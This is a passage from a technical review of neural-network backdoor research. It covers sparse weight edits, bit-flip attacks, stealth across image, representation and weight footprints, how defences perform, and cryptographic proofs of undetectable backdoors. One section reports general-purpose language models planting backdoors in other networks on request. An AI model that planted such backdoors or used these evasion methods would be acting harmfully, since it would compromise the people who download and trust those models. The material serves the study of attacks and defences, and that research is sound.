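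The table gives the number of changes that remained in a VGG16 trained on German traffic signs. The comparison method is the older Trojaning Attack, which has no such penalty.

| Trigger size (% of image) | Trojaning Attack | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,339 | 813 | 617 | 139 |
| 2.25 | 1,092 | 202 | 80 | 13 |
| 4.00 | 87 | 74 | 63 | 3 |
| 6.25 | 60 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

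For a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, the L0 penalty reduced the edit to 13 weights and lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 points. The Trojaning Attack changed 1,092 weights and lowered it by 1.48 points. Under every penalty, a larger trigger reduced the number of weights changed, since it can excite the chosen neuron more strongly. An attacker can thus change fewer weights by using a more conspicuous patch.

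The few changes that the L0 penalty leaves are large, so they can alter many other stored weights when the model is converted to an 8-bit format. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the attacker raises one of them to 3, each of the 255 steps in the range grows from about 0.004 to 0.014. An untouched weight of 0.1 is then stored as about 7 steps from zero instead of about 25. In the traffic-sign model, each of the four L0 edits altered 43,739 stored weights after conversion, including the edit that had originally changed only two. The L1 and L2 edits altered as many weights as before, because their changes were too small to extend the range.

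The effect was even greater in a face-recognition model with 2,622 classes. An L0 edit of four weights became 10.6 million changes after conversion, and clean accuracy fell by 4 points. The L1 penalty produced an edit of five weights that survived conversion intact, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The L1 penalty was therefore the better choice for an attacker who must change few weights in the stored model, even though L0 is the quantity to minimise.

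A percentage of changed weights is hard to interpret without the total. Warnecke and colleagues report that their final backdoor on a commercial accelerator changes 30 parameters, or 0.069%. Thirty is 0.069% of about 43,500, which is roughly the size of the final layer. The whole network, VGG16, has millions of weights, so the backdoor changes a much smaller share of it.

### Counting flipped bits

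A model in memory is a string of bits, and some attackers work by changing individual bits. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, write such a budget as a cap $k$ on the Hamming distance between the original bits $b$ and the altered bits $\hat b$:

$$d_H(b,\hat b)=\|b-\hat b\|_2^2\le k$$

The number of flipped bits equals the sum of squared bit changes because each flipped bit adds exactly 1 to the sum. The paper's attack misclassifies one chosen image without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but the same calculation applies to backdoors.

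This equality concerns the bits, so the weights can still move by very different amounts. In an 8-bit format, flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step, while flipping the highest moves it by 128 steps. The range is much wider for a 32-bit floating-point number, because some of its bits store an exponent. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.50000006, flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives about $1.7\times10^{38}$. All three edits have a Hamming distance of 1 and an L0 norm of 1.

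The number of bit flips that attackers claim to need has fallen steeply. *TBT* (2019) reported sending 92% of test images to the target class by flipping 84 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ProFlip (2021) needed 12 flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to one with OneFlip, which attacks full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) presents SoleFlip, which does the same for models in compressed formats, with an average success rate of 98.9% and almost no loss of clean accuracy. In an 8-bit model, one flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, so success there does not depend on the very large values that floating-point numbers allow.

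In *ROBBIN* (August 2026), Roy, Wang and colleagues objected that such counts include only the flips the attacker intended. Real memory also produces unintended flips, in places that vary between memory modules. For example, an earlier attack, Don't Knock, aims to flip only one bit in each block of memory it disturbs. When Roy and colleagues ran it against an 8-bit VGG16, it disturbed 112 blocks on one module and flipped 3,409 bits in all.

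They also ran OneFlip on three memory modules. On one, it worked well against a ResNet-20 with 90.2% accuracy before the attack. On the other two, the model's clean accuracy fell to 77.7% and 64.2%, and attack success was 83.2% and 66.7%. A VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. A user would notice damage on that scale. Unintended flips in exponent bits are especially harmful to full-precision models such as these.

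Roy and colleagues designed a competing attack that accounts for the unintended flips, and they used the same trigger settings for every method, which may not have suited OneFlip. On a ResNet-20 with unaltered weights, their trigger alone sent 49% of images to the target class in full precision and 62% in the 8-bit format, so the success rates in these tests overstate what the flipped bits contributed. These problems don't weaken the objection to how flips are counted. Their own attack on the 8-bit ResNet-20 involved 70 to 86 flips in total, about as many as *TBT* had claimed seven years earlier.

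### Few trainable numbers, many changed weights

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, published in November 2026, Wang, Lu and Li asked general-purpose language models to plant backdoors by editing the weights of other networks, without any training data. One target was a language model with 494 million weights that sorts news articles into four categories. The table compares the successful edits with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The second column names the model from which changes are counted.

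| Version | Starting model | Weights changed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, full | Original | over 99.99 | 94.79 |
| Clean fine-tuning, low-rank | Original | 69.16 | 95.35 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, full | Clean, full | 99.84 | 94.02 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, low-rank | Clean, low-rank | 96.66 | 94.86 |
| Direct edit | Original | 0.07 | 73.40 |
| Direct edit | Clean, full | 0.02 | 94.50 |
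| Direct edit | Clean, low-rank | 0.11 | 95.16 |

The backdoor worked on every triggered article in all five backdoored versions. Full fine-tuning changed nearly every weight with or without poison, as ordinary training usually does. The direct edits changed tiny percentages of the weights, though even the smallest changed 119,300 of them. Wang and colleagues report only how many weights changed, so we can't tell whether the direct edits were also smaller in L2 or L-infinity.

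The low-rank rows may seem surprising, since low-rank fine-tuning is popular precisely because it trains so few numbers. It leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad \Delta W_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}B_{ik}A_{kj}$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank $r$ is 8, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the million in $W$. But each entry of the update is computed from a row of $B$ and a column of $A$, and is zero only if the products cancel exactly or are all zero. This seldom happens in training, so adding the update to $W$ changes almost every weight. With rank 1, each entry of the update is a single product $b_ia_j$, so 2,000 non-zero numbers change all million weights.

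Low rank restricts the pattern of the changes rather than their number. An edit that changes only the 1,000 weights on the diagonal of $W$ touches 0.1% of the matrix, yet it has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Low-rank fine-tuning can still leave some of a network's weights unchanged, because it may not apply to every matrix and because a number format can round away very small changes. Either might explain the 69.16% in the clean version.

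Edits that changed fewer weights did not reliably do less damage to clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave five language models the same clean ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 to edit, with an accuracy of 91.96%, and four of the edits succeeded on every triggered image. The sparsest of these four changed 29,769 weights, about 0.27% of the network, and clean accuracy fell to 69.47%. Another changed 83,407 weights, nearly three times as many, and accuracy fell only to 90.53%. On a small digit classifier, successful edits changed between 6 and 8,475 weights, and clean accuracy was 94.99% after every one. Each edit was made only once, so these results cannot establish how often sparse edits do harm.

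## Does hiding in one place make an attack more visible in another?

Attacks that barely change the image tend to leave a stronger signal in the network's channels and weights. The tendency is modest, and some attacks do not follow it. Attacks that stand out in the hidden representations also tend to stand out in the weights. It is still unclear whether changing fewer weights makes an attack more visible, because the main metrics measure how concentrated a backdoor is, not how many weights the attacker changed.

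### Ten attacks on four datasets

The broadest evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues. They trained ResNet18 networks with nine data-poisoning attacks on four datasets at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%, which gave 72 backdoored networks. A tenth attack, DFBA, uses no poisoned data, so it added only one network per dataset, for a total of 76. They also ran a smaller set of tests on VGG16 and a small vision transformer.

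They measured each attack in three places. Ten measures describe how much the trigger changes the image, from the total change in pixel values to estimates of how different the image looks to a person. The silhouette score, DSWD and CDBI describe the hidden representations. TAC, UCLC and TUP are the measures for the weights, although TAC actually measures activations.

For each measure, they ranked the networks trained on the same dataset from the smallest footprint (0) to the largest (1). The table gives each attack's average rank.

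| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
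| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in all three places. BppAttack has the smallest in the image, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights. Grond comes closest to hiding everywhere, with an average below 0.5 in every column. DFST is conspicuous in both the image and the representations, so a visible trigger does not guarantee a less conspicuous backdoor inside the network.

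### Which footprints rise and fall together?

Tajalli and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the measures. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no consistent relationship. Each value in the table is the average correlation over all pairs of measures from the places named. The first column of results compares networks only with others trained on the same dataset, while the other columns pool the datasets.

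| Places compared | Within each dataset | All 76 networks | 95% interval | 61 networks with at least 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Representations and representations | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Weights and weights | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Image and weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Image and representations | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 | −0.11 |
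| Representations and weights | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 0.29 |

The intervals apply to the column for all 76 networks. Several networks share each attack and its trigger, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole attacks.

Only the negative correlation between image and weights suggests that hiding an attack in one place makes it more visible in another. With only ten attacks, the interval for that correlation includes zero, so there may be no such relationship. Image and representations are almost uncorrelated. Representations and weights are positively correlated, so attacks that are less visible in one tend to be less visible in the other.

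BppAttack and Narcissus illustrate the pattern on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the data poisoned, both succeeded on almost every triggered image. The L2 norm of the pixel change was 0.525 for BppAttack and 9.98 for Narcissus, 19 times as large. But BppAttack was more visible on all three weight measures, with a TAC of 8.50 compared with 6.23 for Narcissus. Their silhouette scores were nearly the same, at 0.500 and 0.491.

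A correlation of −0.28 may understate the relationship, because it averages over many pairs of individual measures, some of them noisy. The average ranks in the first table give a stronger result. Order the ten attacks by image footprint and again by weight footprint, and let $d$ be the difference between an attack's two positions. The squares of these differences add up to 287, so Spearman's rank correlation is about

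$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times287}{10\times99}\approx-0.74$$

This is still a comparison of only ten attacks, however, and the averages include backdoors that mostly failed.

Part of the relationship may also come from how TUP is calculated. Among pairs of measures from different places, total pixel change and TUP have the strongest correlation, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. TUP divides each channel's response to the trigger by the response of a clean model. Suppose the backdoor adds 8 to a channel's response. If the trigger moves the clean model's channel by 2, the ratio is $(2+8)/2=5$. If a more visible trigger moves it by 8, the ratio is $(8+8)/8=2$. A larger change to the image can therefore lower TUP even when the backdoor adds the same amount.

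Some measures are also closely related, which makes agreement within one place look stronger. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without TUP, CDBI and one image measure. The average correlation within a place was still higher than the average between places, but the gap fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The two remaining weight measures, TAC and UCLC, had a pooled correlation of only 0.05, so an attack that is well hidden in the weights by one measure may not be by the other.

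### DFBA and Grond

DFBA, which edits one channel per layer, has the largest footprint in the weights, while Grond, which trains the whole network, has the smallest. This contrast appears on every dataset and looks like a trade-off between the number of changed weights and stealth.

| Dataset | TAC, DFBA | TAC, Grond | UCLC, DFBA | UCLC, Grond | UCLC, clean model | Grond's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
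| CIFAR-10 | 413 | 2.43 | 17.8 | 3.60 | 6.09 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 413 | 6.00 | 17.7 | 3.78 | 4.92 | 58.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 959 | 21.9 | 21.2 | 4.33 | 4.19 | 76.3 |
| Imagenette | 959 | 4.20 | 18.7 | 3.14 | 5.31 | 60.2 |

These measures cannot establish that trade-off. UCLC and TAC describe only the most extreme channel, so they are high when one channel is unusually powerful or sensitive to the trigger, however many weights the attacker changed. Tajalli and colleagues did not count changed weights, and only one of the ten attacks, DFBA, changes few of them. The other nine train the whole network, which changes nearly every weight, yet their TAC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.1 to 14.3. Much of the variation in TAC is therefore unrelated to the number of changed weights.

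DFBA and Grond also differ in their triggers, access and aims. Grond evens out conspicuous channels during training, so its low UCLC is partly by design. Training the whole network does not by itself produce a low UCLC, since BadNets and BppAttack both have a higher UCLC than the clean model on CIFAR-10.

Grond has less of an advantage on TAC. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the data poisoned, Narcissus had a lower TAC than Grond (2.15 versus 2.30) and a higher success rate (98.9% versus 76.6%). On Tiny-ImageNet, Grond's UCLC was slightly above the clean model's. Adap-Blend with 0.3% poisoning did better than Grond there on both UCLC (4.14) and TAC (20.5), and its success rate was also higher, at 81.6%.

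DFBA does not stand out on every weight measure. Its TUP on CIFAR-10 was 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets, because TUP averages over all the channels in the last convolutional layer and DFBA uses only one. An inspector has to look at the most extreme channel to find a backdoor like this.

### When a quiet backdoor is a failed one

A trigger that rarely changes the label may also barely change the hidden representations, so a small footprint can mean that the backdoor does not work. On Imagenette, BppAttack had a TAC of 59.2 with 5% poisoning and 0.394 with 0.3% poisoning, but at the lower rate it succeeded on only 1.0% of triggered images.

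Adap-Patch shows how a failed attack can distort a comparison. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it had the lowest DSWD of any network on that dataset, 0.765, but it succeeded only 30.1% of the time. With 0.3% poisoning, it succeeded 92.2% of the time and its DSWD was 1.91, the same as for BppAttack at 5%. The low DSWD at 5% poisoning therefore seems to have resulted from the attack's failure. The silhouette score, however, fell from 0.254 at 5% to 0.050 at 0.3%, so the working backdoor was hard to separate into a group.

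Qi and colleagues hide Adap-Patch with triggered images that keep their correct labels. These images can also weaken the attack, which may explain why it succeeded less often on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate. On the other three datasets, the attack did worse at the lower rate, where it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

To check whether failed attacks had shaped their conclusions, Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 networks with success rates below 60%, then raised the cutoff to 80%, which removed 25. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights. With the 60% cutoff, the pooled correlation between image and weights strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32, although its interval still included zero. Failed attacks therefore do not explain the apparent trade-off. The agreement between representations and weights fell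 from 0.35 to 0.29, so failed attacks account for part of it.

The stricter cutoff left only one network each for Adap-Patch and Grond, both trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers retrained each 14 times with different random seeds and target classes, giving 15 runs per attack. They compared the results with 28 networks backdoored by BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack.

| Attack | Measure | Range over 15 runs | Smallest footprint among the 28 networks |
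|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | Silhouette (lower is quieter) | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Adap-Patch | CDBI (higher is quieter) | 1.42 to 10.76 | 0.73 |
| Grond | UCLC (lower is quieter) | 3.44 to 4.60 | 6.04 |
| Grond | TUP (lower is quieter) | 1.68 to 1.87 | 3.61 |

Every Grond run succeeded at least 80% of the time, as did 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs, so failed attacks don't explain their small footprints on these measures. On DSWD and TAC, however, they overlapped with the ordinary attacks. The comparison also left out Narcissus. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poisoning, Narcissus had a lower silhouette score than Adap-Patch (−0.007 versus 0.050) and a higher success rate, but its trigger was more visible.

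An attacker can keep the image footprint small without sacrificing the success rate. BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest image footprints, and their success rates were close to 100%. In the other two places, the backdoors with the smallest footprints succeeded less often. For example, an Adap-Patch network on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest footprint in the representations but succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Some of the apparent trade-off between hiding in one place and hiding in another may therefore be a trade-off between hiding and success.

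Failed attacks also complicate the comparison between architectures. Attacks ranked similarly by their footprint in the representations of ResNet18 and VGG16, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on Kendall's tau, a stricter scale. Between ResNet18 and the vision transformer, the correlation was 0.35. But on the transformer, BppAttack succeeded on 3.5% of triggered images and WaNet on 22.1%, so their small footprints there are weak evidence of stealth. TAC and UCLC are designed for convolutional channels, and the researchers did not apply them to the transformer. The apparent trade-off between stealth in the image and stealth in the weights was therefore observed only in convolutional networks.

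### What defences find

If an attack's footprint matters in practice, a defence that examines the place where it appears should be able to use it. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, correcting for the dataset and each attack's original success rate. Attacks with smaller footprints tended to survive better when the defence examined the same place where the footprint was measured, but no measure predicted the results of every defence.

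Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested backdoor removal on a larger scale in the 2025 paper that introduced Grond. They tested Grond and 12 earlier attacks against 17 defences. Four of the defences prune suspicious channels or neurons, five fine-tune the network, and the rest try to detect backdoored models, triggered inputs or poisoned training data. The table shows attack success rates for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 before and after pruning or fine-tuning. The last column gives the lowest rate that any of those nine defences achieved.

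| Attack | Before (%) | Average after pruning (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| BppAttack | 99.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| BadNets | 100 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| Blend | 100 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 0.3 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 66.1 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
| DFBA | 100 | 5.0 | 54.6 | 0.03 |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 80.1 |

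WaNet and BppAttack have nearly invisible triggers, and both were easier to remove than BadNets and Blend. This fits the negative correlation between an attack's footprint in the image and its footprint in the weights. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also applied Grond's method of evening out channels to other attacks. The method helped BadNets, Blend and Narcissus survive pruning but made little difference to WaNet and BppAttack, which fits their suspicion that fainter triggers need more influential features.

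Pruning reduced DFBA's success rate to between 0.03% and 9.57%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy in three of the four cases. The most effective method was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. DFBA's path is inactive on clean images, which protects clean accuracy but also makes the path easy for this defence to remove. Another method, which removes channels with a high UCLC and needs no images, cut DFBA's success rate to 9.57% but left Grond's at 87.9%.

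DFBA did much better against two of the five fine-tuning methods, I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), which left its success rate at 100%. Both search for changes to the image that fool the network, then train the network to resist them. The search probably fails because DFBA's path stays inactive until the image closely matches the trigger, so small changes to an ordinary image don't reveal which further changes would activate it. A backdoor can therefore have a very large footprint and still survive defences that do not look for it directly.

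In one test, ordinary fine-tuning cut DFBA's success rate to 10.1%, but the attack's designers found that it stayed at 100% after retraining. The difference may be due to weight decay, accidental activation of the backdoor path, or different training settings in the two tests.

Grond's resistance depends heavily on evening out the channels. On InceptionNeXt, another convolutional network, the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM cut the share of triggered images that received the target label to 2.4% when Grond skipped this step. When Grond included it, the share after the defence was still 92.0%. The step lowered the network's clean accuracy before the defence only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.1%.

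Grond was less resistant on some other networks. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced its success rate to between 16.9% and 23.9%, depending on which network the attacker used to design the trigger. On VGG16, I-BAU reduced it to 14.5% in one case and 76.5% in another.

Someone with access to the training data could sometimes find Grond's poisoned images too. When the attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a defence called CT found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images, with 671 false alarms. When the attack poisoned half as many images, CT found only 115 of the 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. Grond's success rate fell only from 99.4% to 95.8%, so the attacker could avoid this defence and still succeed almost as often. But the threat model assumes that users download the finished network, so they may never see the training data.

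Xu, Koffas and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in the image, the representations and the weights, and suggest that stealth in the representations is a by-product of stealth in the other two. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, repeats the assessment that Grond is stealthy in all three. Later measurements give only partial support, since Grond's silhouette score with 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 was 0.435, not far below the 0.507 for BadNets. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek worked on both Grond and the later measurement study, so the two papers are not fully independent. Other researchers have published little that could settle the matter, since only 9 of the 183 papers in the survey report any results on an attack's stealthiness.

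### A possible counterexample in the final layer

A backdoor can change few weights and still avoid forming an obvious group in the hidden representations. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who starts with a clean model that the user trusts. The attacker has all the training data but may change only the final layer, and passes the edit off as fine-tuning. A user who compared the two models would find identical encoders.

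The attacker constructs hidden representations that lie in the gaps between the target class and other classes, then retrains the final layer to give them the target label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adjusts each image slightly until its representation is close to one of these. The image can therefore keep some features of its original class.

For ResNet18, the attack changed about 5,000 of 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 (0.05%), 88,000 on German traffic signs (0.8%) and 409,000 on Tiny ImageNet (3.7%). These counts match the size of the whole final layer, which on Tiny ImageNet has 409,600 weights (200 classes times 2,048 inputs). The budget therefore restricts the attacker to the final layer but does not cap the number of weights changed there, so it grows with the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the smallest edit that would work.

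The table gives the adjusted Rand index for activation clustering, where a value closer to 0 means that the poisoned images were better hidden.

| Dataset | BadNets | WaNet | Mode mixture | Success of mode mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 94 |

The mode-mixture attack had the lowest index in both cases, although BadNets and WaNet changed almost every weight. So an attack can hide better from this test without changing more weights. But an index of 0.40 or 0.48 still indicates considerable separation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to hide in the representations, such as adversarial embedding and Wasserstein Backdoor, may hide better while changing many more weights.

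The attack also depends much more on the trigger. When BadNets and WaNet could change only the final layer on CIFAR-10, their success rates fell to 14%, because the clean encoder had never learned to recognise their triggers. The mode-mixture attacker avoids this by using the encoder to guide a new change for each image. Unlike an attacker with a fixed patch, this attacker needs access to the encoder when using the backdoor and up to 5,000 optimisation steps for each batch of images.

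This makes the attack hard to distinguish from an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that fools an unmodified network. In one test, the researchers moved images to the target class's ordinary representations instead of into the gap. Since the encoder is unchanged, an image that got there would probably fool the clean model too. Moving images there took an average pixel change of 2.90 in L2 norm on CIFAR-10 and 16.80 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1.28 and 6.03 to reach the gap. The edited layer seems to make the attack less visible in the image, but some of its success may not depend on the backdoor. Running the same altered images through the clean model would show how much the edit contributes.

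The measures on which DFBA stands out would not detect this edit. UCLC, as Tajalli and colleagues use it, covers the convolutional channels, which are identical in the clean and backdoored models. TAC would also be the same in both models for any given image change, so the ratio in TUP would be exactly 1. An inspector would have to examine the final layer instead. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a scanner that does this without data, using 62 indicators of unusual weights. A user who still has the trusted model could more simply put back the original final layer, which restores the clean model exactly.

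## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

A scanner looks for particular signs of a backdoor, and an attacker who knows the scanner can try to suppress them. Cryptographers use a stricter standard, under which a backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient test can find it, including tests nobody has invented yet. Researchers proved in 2022 that some simple networks can contain such backdoors, and in two papers from May 2026 researchers tried to extend the result to modern image classifiers. What these proofs mean in practice depends on which clean models the backdoored models are compared with.

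### What a proof of undetectability claims

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define undetectability through a game. A challenger tosses a coin and gives an inspector either a backdoored model or a clean one, drawn at random from a stated distribution of clean models. The inspector can read every weight and knows how the attack works, but does not know the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. The inspector's advantage is

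$$\left|\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{backdoored})-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{clean})\right|$$

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1, while one that flags every model has an advantage of zero.

The attack is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test approaches zero as the network's layers get wider. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition doesn't cover slower tests or bound a test's advantage for a network of a particular width.

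The proof also needs a hardness assumption, a belief that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution. Here the problem is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The inspector receives several lists of $d$ random numbers and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$$

In the first case, the numbers vary equally in every direction. In the second, the variance is $1+\theta$ along a hidden direction $v$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The hidden direction is sparse, meaning only $k$ of its $d$ entries are non-zero. An inspector who knew $v$ could measure the variance along it. The assumption is that without $v$, no efficient method does much better than guessing when $\theta$ is small enough. Nobody has proved this, but an efficient method that did would also solve the planted clique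 problem, which is to detect a small, fully connected group of points in a random graph. Computer scientists widely believe that problem is intractable.

### The 2022 result

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. One of its constructions, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adds a check for a digital signature alongside the classifier. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes the check, so an inspector who can only query the model cannot find the backdoor, though one who can read the weights can find the check easily.

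Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from inspectors who can read the weights, but only in two simple kinds of model. One kind uses random Fourier features, a fixed set of random functions of the input. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which sorts inputs into two classes by comparing the neurons' activations with a threshold. Each neuron's weights are drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ in the clean network and from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$ in the backdoored one. The attacker activates the backdoor by shifting an input along $v$. Telling the two networks apart is the sparse PCA problem.

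The comparison is natural here because the clean network's weights are random. By contrast, training shapes the weights of a modern classifier, and nobody has an exact description of the resulting distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it reveals nothing beyond what it computes. Their method applies to arbitrary networks, but such obfuscation still requires too much computation to use.

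### Sparse Backdoor

Choudhary and colleagues supply the missing distribution themselves. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a trained classifier. It adds a signal along a hidden direction, along with random noise. Let $w$ be the original weights leading into one neuron, $\eta$ the noise, and $\xi s$ the signal along direction $s$. The theorem compares

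$$w+\eta\quad\text{(clean reference)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad w+\eta+\xi s\quad\text{(backdoored)}$$

Each entry of $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$ turns this into the sparse PCA problem with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Any efficient test that could separate the two models would therefore also solve sparse PCA. The theorem requires $\theta$ to grow more slowly than

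$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons whose incoming weights the attacker changes.

The clean reference is thus the original model with noise added. Choudhary and colleagues argue this is fair because the noise does not change what the model does. The predicted label stays the same if the noise moves every class score by less than half of the top class's lead over the runner-up. A detector that called the noisy model backdoored would be wrong, so a sound detector must distinguish it from the backdoored one.

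In the experiments, the noisy and original models gave the same label to between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images. But on the smallest network, the condition that guarantees an unchanged label held for only 77% to 88% of images.

Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy reference model. The theorem limits detectors that must accept harmless noisy models, so it does not rule out a test for the noise itself. Such a test would flag the clean reference as often as the backdoored model, so its advantage in the game would be zero. But if honest publishers never add this kind of noise, a website that hosts models could use the test to reject every noisy model and lose little.

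### Why a sparse signal needs dense noise

The hidden direction is sparse, but the backdoor changes every weight in the final layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 512 weights per class, and the theorem's direction uses 22 of those 512 coordinates. The signal alone would change $22\times10=220$ weights. The noise changes all 5,120, because the proof relies on random variation in every coordinate to hide which ones carry the signal. Without noise, $\tau$ would be zero and $\theta$ infinite.

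For this proof to hold, the attacker therefore has to change many more weights in the affected layer than the signal requires. The total is still only about 0.05% of the network's weights, because the attack does not change the encoder. In the experiments, Choudhary and colleagues also used a version whose direction is sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates, so the signal itself could affect most of the layer's weights.

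### Do the tested models fit the theorem?

The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows attack success after 20 rounds of fine-tuning the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy of noisy reference (%) | Accuracy of backdoored model (%) | Attack success (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
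| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
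| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

On ResNet-18, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, while the noise alone barely changed it. An inspector with labelled test images could often tell the backdoored model from the one with only noise by measuring their accuracy, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold at these sizes. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns ever wider networks. On the vision transformer, the gap was much smaller, at 0.2 to 1.4 points.

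The signal was also very strong. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the expression that limits $\theta$ is

$$22\sqrt{\frac{\log 512}{10}}\approx17$$

while the reported settings for ResNet-18 put $\theta$ between about 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these values are compatible with the theorem because the ratio $\theta/k$ did not rise systematically with layer width. That supports a claim about how the attack scales, but it does not establish that these particular models are hard to detect.

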